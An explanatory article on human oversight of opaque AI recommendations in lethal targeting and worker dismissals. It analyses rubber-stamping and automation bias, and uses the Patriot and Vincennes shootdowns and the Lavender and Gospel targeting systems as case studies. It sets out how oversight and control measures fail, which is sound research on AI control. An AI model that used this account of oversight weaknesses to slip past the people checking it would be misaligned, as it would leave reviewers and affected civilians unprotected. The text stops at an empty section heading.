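# Human oversight of opaque AI recommendations in military and management decisions

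## How opaque recommendations reach a human decision-maker

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person with the authority to change a system's operation or effects supervises it. Armed forces and employers both depend on this oversight. Some militaries use software that searches surveillance data for possible targets, and some companies use software that scores workers and proposes warnings or dismissals. In both cases, an officer or manager formally approves the decision. A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to the person who formally makes a decision. In the workplace, such systems are part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers.

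Many of these recommendations are opaque, meaning that the person acting on one sees a score, a label or a proposed action but cannot inspect or check the grounds for it. This makes it unclear how much the person's approval is worth. A review is substantive when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when the output is wrong. Rubber-stamping is approval without any examination that could lead to a different decision. Since both end in the same signature, they can only be distinguished by looking at what happened before it was given.

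### From data to approval

A target recommendation begins as satellite images, sensor readings and phone signals. Older military software sorted such data by rules that people had written. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, by the international-law researcher Villar, describes newer systems in which a model derives its own rules from training data, picks out the features that those rules make relevant, and groups people or objects that share them. This produces a target profile, a recommended target that lacks only authorisation. An operator sees the profile and either rejects it or approves it for a strike.

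Villar argues that the important selection has already been made by the time a recommendation reaches the operator. The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses legal protection only while doing so. Someone therefore has to know what the person is doing at that moment, and in what setting. A profile built from correlations leaves out much of this information, so the operator approves a conclusion without seeing the circumstances that would support or refute it. Villar calls such approval "nominal input". She exempts software that only displays the gathered information and leaves the legal assessment to the operator. Villar analyzes a type of design and did not observe operators at work, so she can explain how context gets lost but not how often.

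A recommendation to dismiss someone can follow the same path. In an invented example, a call centre's phone system logs the length of each call, the pauses between calls and customer ratings. Head office chose these measures, which record ten minutes spent calming a distressed caller only as one long call. A model combines the measures into a score, and the software ranks the staff and flags the bottom five per cent. The site manager sees a name, a red mark and a draft letter of dismissal. She can refuse to sign the letter, but other people have already decided what to measure, how to weight it and where to set the cutoff. She also does not see the worker just above the cutoff whose record is almost identical.

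The cut-off also limits which mistakes an approver can correct, because she can strike a wrong entry from the list but is unlikely to notice what was left off it.

Narrowing the choice can also help. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a hiring tool that would set aside the applicants whom a model had clearly assessed fairly, leaving the reviewer more time for the doubtful ones. They also point to conformal prediction, a statistical method in which the model gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The decision is automatic if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. The call-centre manager has no such guarantee about the bottom five per cent, and nobody has told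 her how often it contains the people who do the job badly.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. Each calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy is the easiest cause of opacity to remedy, at least in principle. A vendor may treat the weights behind a worker's score as a trade secret, and an intelligence service may classify the method behind a target list. In both cases the owner could explain the output but chooses not to, sometimes because workers who know the formula can game it or an enemy who knows the method can evade it. Explaining the output only to the person who approves the recommendation would often be enough.

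A recommendation can be opaque to an approver who lacks technical knowledge, even though the information needed to understand it may already be on the screen. A manager may not understand a system that is transparent to the engineer who built it. Training and explanations in plain terms both help in this case.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish complex systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow its workings given unlimited time, but the model has too many weights and connections to go through, or its developers retrain it every few weeks and a full review arrives too late. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, knows what parts of the model represent. Wood and Rebera hold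 that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. An explanation of such a model is a simplification, and the approver usually cannot tell how faithful it is. Whether such explanations make reviewers better at their work has to be tested by experiment.

However, an approver does not always need to know how a model reached its recommendation. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. The human reviewer watches the video footage, sees no weapon and takes no further action. The review works even though the model is opaque, because the reviewer can check the claim "this person is armed" against the footage. She would have much less to check if the claim were "this person belongs to an armed group" or "this worker will go on underperforming". Effective review therefore depends largely on what the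 output claims and whether the approver has her own evidence to test it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system or the organisation takes it. A human on the loop supervises the system, which acts unless they intervene.

Neither phrase indicates whether the person is able to judge the action. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor to control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to a machine, and an operator is part of the circuit. Decision systems have no such return path. In ordinary speech, to keep a colleague "in the loop" means to keep her informed without expecting her to act. Wilson and colleagues think that the phrase lets readers mistake being informed for having control, and they call its promotional use "humanwashing", by analogy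 with greenwashing. Their criticism of the loose usage is fair, but the narrower definitions remain useful because a law or a contract has to specify who must act before a strike or a dismissal can proceed.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Green (2021) distinguishes two forms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radar operator overlooks an approaching aircraft because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a manager might follow a system's recommendation to dismiss a worker for absence even though she has a hospital letter explaining it.

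Carelessness only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. Sterz and colleagues point out that people act rationally when they turn their attention from a reliable system to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can then produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. Greater accuracy can therefore make the remaining errors harder for a human to catch. Timing also matters, because a judge who sees a high risk score before forming a view of the defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score. One possible remedy, which Sterz and colleagues mention, is to withhold the output until the reviewer has made up her own mind.

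Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Green collects evidence that people discount accurate recommendations as well as accept bad ones. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and detention rates rose as a result. Distrust of the algorithm may not have been the only reason, since a judge also risks blame if a released defendant commits a crime. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a clearer military example of how human intervention can do harm. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

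A count of overrides therefore proves little. A reviewer who rejects a third of all recommendations may be rejecting the wrong third.

### Who answers for the outcome

Opacity also makes it harder to assign responsibility, which normally depends on who knew what was happening and could have stopped it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, because no one had enough knowledge or control. Andreas Matthias raised the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007.

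Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, show how a gap can open, without bad faith, between the people who understand a system and the people who feel responsible for its use. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The same gap could open between a software vendor and a personnel manager who uses the software to decide on a dismissal.

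To prevent this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, the requirement that a system's actions answer to human reasons and trace back to a person who understands their role. Their tracking condition demands that the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a true belief is knowledge only if the believer would have dropped it had it been false, and would have held it had it been true. Applied to a strike, the test has two halves:

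- if children were present at the target, the method would report children;
- if no children were present, it would not report them.

Both halves concern what would happen if circumstances changed, so a good record on past cases is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The call-centre score has the same defect if it depends on the length of calls but the employer's reason for dismissing people is bad work.

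The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for its effects. This is a demanding requirement for a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, from its accuracy and explosive power to the chance that an enemy might take control of it.

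Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a commander who sets the limits of an operation in advance could satisfy both. An operator could also approve every action without satisfying either. The conditions do not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he or she is in control of it.

People tend to blame someone for a failure even when nobody in particular is at fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system he had limited control over, and the technology's reputation survives. Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut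 off the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and the coolant drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made it worse, but objects that the attention on them hid the roles of the control room's designers and of the managers, who had known about the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Someone who approves opaque recommendations is at least as exposed to blame, because her name is on the decision and the choice of data and cut-off appears nowhere in the file. She may still not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment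 on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

### Whether a reviewer makes matters worse

Green extends this worry into a general argument against oversight rules. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, and Green finds that most of the research contradicts the assumption that they can. He argues that the rules also do harm, because a ban on solely automated decisions encourages an agency to add a nominal reviewer and keep using the algorithm. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court acknowledged the imperfections of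 COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but accepted its use in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The reviewer's presence thus becomes a justification for using a flawed tool, and when the tool causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer.

Removing the human also removes a check. With no one looking at the footage, the unarmed person in Wood and Rebera's example has no protection. Green himself cites evidence that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that predicts which children the authorities will take from their homes. He wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He does not want governments to abandon oversight and rely on autonomous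 algorithms.

The dispute is ultimately about the burden of proof. Wood and Rebera trust trained judgment and good character, which they consider impossible to quantify, so an agency could hardly offer them as evidence that meets Green's standard. The two positions may be closer than they look, because an agency can count how many wrong recommendations a reviewer rejects even if she cannot explain how she recognised them.

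### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer the most usable test of a review arrangement. They argue that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference, as when an officer's rejection stops a strike. A manager has no such power if head office processes a dismissal whatever she enters. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a pseudo-option and distinguish it from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line at great cost.

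Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. This knowledge can be incomplete if it is enough for the task. The reviewer who can watch the footage has it, but the manager who sees only a red mark does not.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. An operator who has gone a night without sleep may have the footage and the authority but fail to use either. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander also fails this condition, so self-control depends partly on how the employer designs the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses this design question and connects the four conditions with what makes work motivating and satisfying.

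An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting staff has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation to dismiss someone. Sterz and colleagues also note that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output pass if they expect to have trouble justifying the override.

On the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right aims. Someone who lacked causal power or epistemic access was in no position to prevent the harm, and so does not deserve blame for it. Competence is not a separate condition because it consists largely of knowing what to do and being able to do it.

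Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how fully each condition must be met in a given setting. Someone still has to decide how much time a reviewer needs to assess a recommended strike or dismissal, and how much of the underlying evidence she must see.

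## Air defence errors: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

Air-defence crews acted on automated classifications long before today's machine-learning systems existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the Patriot computers misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted the classifications. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew fired believing it was diving towards them. After all three fatal mistakes, official investigators worked out what the crews could see and how long they had to decide.

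### The Tornado

Patriot combines a ground-based radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies the objects the radar tracks and marks them with symbols on the crew's screen. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in London), a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, apparently coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide what to do. They queried the track electronically, received no reply and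 launched a missile, which killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The computer's classification was wrong because its criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield fitted them. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat.

Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends an electronic query and a friendly aircraft answers with a code, should have prevented the mistake. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the Tornado also carried the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, which set off no warning in the cockpit. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor,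 although loading them would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed. The computer used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the missing reply was already part of the reason for the classification it appeared to confirm. The crew would have needed a wider view of the airspace to get independent evidence, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

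The crew might have avoided the shootdown by waiting, because the Board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, as they would need to against a real missile. It had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

Ten days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 as its pilot was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the battalion's commanders had already introduced a new precaution because they wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready again.

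Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, the officer coordinating the batteries, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because a battery under the director's command was in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and hit the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

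Hawley's account of the Tornado shootdown also differs from the Ministry of Defence's. The Ministry describes a crew that launched a missile, whereas Hawley implies that the batteries were already in automatic mode. If so, the crew had to decide whether to stop the launch. The standby order was meant to put a person back in the loop, but it failed because that person did not understand what the order would trigger.

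### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and probably stopped every one. Over the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier will raise false alarms. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 sorties, it would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in five would be wrong. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had performed badly in many exercises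 before the war.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the crews' trust to Patriot's history. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s built for nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted almost any risk. The Army's first guidance told Patriot units not to use the mode. After they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, confidence grew, and the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Training consisted largely of what Army investigators later called "rote drills". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone at the console.

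Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust the system. Hawley goes further than either and doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. A general who asked him for help described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

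### What Aegis displayed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship on its way to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He was on the staff of US Central Command, whose forces he was investigating, and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. But he could compare the crew's memories second by second with the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computer and weapons system.

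The crew had three main sources of information about the aircraft:

- **The operators' consoles** gave the course, speed, altitude and IFF code of a selected track. Aegis recorded a continuous climb and only one code, 6760 in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too.
- **The large screens** in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, with a text label that a crew member had changed to "F-14", the type of an Iranian fighter. They could not show altitude in real time.
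- **A separate IFF indicator** briefly showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The crew associated this code with Iranian F-14s.

The Mode II reading probably came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner at take-off, but the indicator kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew away. A military aircraft on the ground may have replied, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

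Later accounts simplify this evidence in opposite directions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". Aegis could not do this, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Snopes states that no console showed a Mode II signal. That is true of the data Aegis recorded, but several sailors reported seeing one on the separate indicator. The investigators could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had selected on their displays, so the tapes show what was available to these officers but not what they looked at.

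### How the crew came to fire

After someone called the aircraft an F-14, most of the team stopped questioning the label. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire at that distance because the aircraft was not emitting military radar signals. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. These warnings identified it mainly by its course and speed, and Fogarty thought a pilot might not have realised they were meant for him.

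In the last minute, a petty officer reported over the internal network that the aircraft was descending. The air-warfare officer, Rogers's main adviser on the threat, passed this on as fact, although the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. He later testified that the data had meant nothing to him at that moment because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. When Rogers gave the order to fire, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft, it was at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing.

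Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously distorted the data to match that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer might have read out the shrinking distance and others might have mistaken it for altitude. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, sailors read the civilian code and the rising altitude, and two of them thought the plane was a pilgrimage flight. Their ship was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

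The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, said the report of a descent was possibly "pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. By his reasoning, Rogers might have fired even if his crew had read the consoles correctly, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had no proof that it was harmless.

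### Opposite errors

A general instruction to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have corrected one of these errors and encouraged the other. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to defer to the computer, and more deference might have helped the officers on the *Vincennes*. If the Patriot crews had been more distrustful, they might not have shot down the Tornado, but they would also have responded more slowly to nine real missiles. The same distrust would have given the officers on the *Vincennes* another reason to ignore their consoles.

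The Patriot crews fit the usual description of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* as their example of algorithm aversion, but it is a less clear case because the crew never judged Aegis unreliable. They believed a stray reading from one instrument, then believed one another, and the officer who could have checked did not do so.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help to identify the failures. All three crews had causal power. The Tornado battery could have waited, Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and Rogers held his fire once. The tactical director could have prevented the shot but did not know that the order would cause it.

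The main weakness in each case was that the operators lacked information they needed to make a sound decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were cut off from the wider air picture and had no reliable way to check the symbol on their screen. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. On the *Vincennes*, the consoles showed the correct altitude, but it did not reach the man who made the decision, and no instrument could have identified the type of aircraft.

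Stress weakened self-control on the *Vincennes*. A gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its training, but its drills in firing early had not prepared it to pause. As for intentions, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. Fogarty rejected the charge, and Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles supports him. The Patriot inquiries blamed neither shootdown on malice.

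### Responsibility and reform

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown formally blamed no one. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. After the loss of the F/A-18, a US Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The F/A-18 case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since the fault began in the machine and its procedures.

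Fogarty recommended no punishment for anyone on the *Vincennes*. Crist nevertheless sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check the information he gave the captain. Crowe objected, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The United States offered compensation to the victims' families.

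Fogarty's inquiry into Flight 655 asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft, and to train crews with simulated civilian traffic. Crowe wanted the most important data separated from the rest, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. In Britain, the RAF's commander called for a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

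Patriot units were no longer allowed to fire without Air Force approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting approval can take longer than the time available to respond to a ballistic missile. The rule therefore largely took Patriot out of the war, but it was never tested because Iraq fired no more missiles. The Army later added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. However, it did not lengthen the training much and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

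## Lavender and Gospel: target recommendations in Gaza

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be flying at them. The Israeli intelligence officers who checked names for air strikes on Gaza worked fast because their commanders kept demanding more targets, not because the people on their screens posed an immediate threat to them.

After the attack led by Hamas on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems to help choose what and whom to bomb. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender covers people and, by most accounts, rates how likely each is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The IDF and some of its officers disagree about how thoroughly staff checked the recommendations. One officer has described spending 20 seconds on a name, while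 the IDF says that an analyst must examine every target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports about these systems unless the IDF gives them access to the systems.

### What the systems propose

Much of what is public about Gospel comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. Gospel uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to search a store of intelligence called "the pool", which includes intercepted communications, satellite images and social network data. It returns the coordinates of a tunnel, a rocket or another military object. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets, and a former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets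 each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's list of places and people to strike. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), cites reports that Gospel recommended private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Such a recommendation is harder for an analyst to check than a claim about a buried rocket, which she can compare with the satellite image. The case for targeting a home depends on how well founded the suspicion about its resident is.

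Lavender produces suspicions of this kind. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made the system public, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, engineers trained the model on data about known members of the two groups. The model then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants for people with similar features, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The Post's sources also described a score, which they said rose if a person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed phone numbers and addresses.

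Some of these features are weak evidence, especially in a war. A militant may change phones to avoid surveillance, but one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, and the fighting displaced almost the whole population. The model also wrongly flagged people who communicated like militants, including militants' relatives, police officers and civil-defence workers. Some of these errors came from the training data. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers among their examples.

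### How the threshold changes the list

Someone has to choose the score above which a person is marked for attack. The head of the Israeli military's AI centre, whom +972 names only as "Col. Yoav", described the procedure for a similar system in a 2023 lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. B. also said that the length of the list kept changing, and that the often-quoted figure of 37,000 names was its peak.

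Lowering the threshold can add wrong names much faster than right ones, because people who belong to no armed group vastly outnumber those who do. Israeli military intelligence keeps a separate list of 47,653 people whom it considers active members of the two armed wings, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025. That is about 2 per cent of Gaza's population. Suppose, then, that a model scores a million people, of whom 20,000 are members. The remaining figures in this example are invented:

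| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members marked | 10,000 of 20,000 | 15,000 of 20,000 |
| Non-members marked | 980 of 980,000 | 9,800 of 980,000 |
| Names on the list | 10,980 | 24,800 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 9% | 40% |

The lower threshold a little more than doubles the list but puts ten times as many non-members on it. The strict threshold misses half the members. Someone has to decide how many wrongly marked people are acceptable for each additional member identified, because the model's output cannot settle this.

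The best-known figure for Lavender's accuracy is hard to use. +972 reports that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and about two weeks into the war received approval to adopt the lists without individual checks. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 13 per cent through chance alone. More seriously, +972 does not report which threshold the army was using when the sample was drawn. If the army lowered it afterwards, the error rate on the longer list was probably above 10 per cent.

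The error rate also depends on who counts as an operative. B. said that under a broader definition the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A checker who accepts that definition will find fewer errors on the same list.

### What each side says about the review

According to officers who spoke to +972, the army told them to treat Lavender's output on junior suspects practically as an order. They did not have to find out why the model had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The only identity check they had to make was that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. said he could do this by listening to the person's voice, and that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check on the expected harm to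 civilians came afterwards.

The IDF denies this. In an April 2024 statement published by the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF (2024) later set out its procedure on its website and still defended it in an October 2026 update. Under this procedure, an analyst examines the basis of a suggestion and any other relevant intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

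The denial that Lavender predicts anything is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Three people told the Post that it scores people on how likely they are to be militants, and Col. Yoav had publicly described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known ones. The IDF's description of the procedure is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts of what they did, because it describes what the regulations require. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an essay by Christopher Elliott that takes this view. Lavender may have been meant as a store of intelligence for looking up persons of interest, but in practice the army may have used it as a "validation tool".

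The Post's investigation, which draws on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, supports parts of both accounts. Many analysts did have to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours. But at the start of the war the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person, who did not object to halving the work in wartime, said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male.

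The evidence on Lavender is narrower than the number of publications suggests. The Guardian's April 2024 report, as extracted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes the same testimony about 37,000 names as +972. Nadibaidze and colleagues say that most public information about the Israeli systems comes from +972 and its partner Local Call, and they present their review as a guide to trends, not a definitive description. They list Lavender's targets as "double-checked by humans" in their summary table, although they report in the text that the cross-checks stopped. The Post did its own interviews, but some of its sources may also have spoken to +972, and readers can't check because both outlets protect their sources' identities.

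### Seconds or hours

In a footnote to their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues call the account of a review lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only Dwoskin (2024), which appears to be the Post's investigation.

The Post's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against any claim that officers always decided in seconds, but it does not show that B. was wrong about his own work. The person who described a check of only the target's sex supports his account. The explanation about confidence levels is also compatible with it. Commanders who accept a 10 per cent error rate have a reason to stop checking targets individually, and B. said that the army stopped after concluding that the system was right most of the time.

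The length of the review probably varied with the target and the date. One officer told +972 that only a senior commander justified an analyst's time, and B. said that his colleagues made fuller checks at first. +972's sources also disagree about how long the army attacked junior suspects on a large scale. An officer, E., said this stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another source said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war. If E. is right, the large-scale attacks were ending around the time +972 says the army approved the automatic use of the lists. This evidence shows at most that some officers, for some period, approved strikes on junior suspects after checking little more than their sex. The number of such strikes is unknown.

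### What an officer could learn in the time

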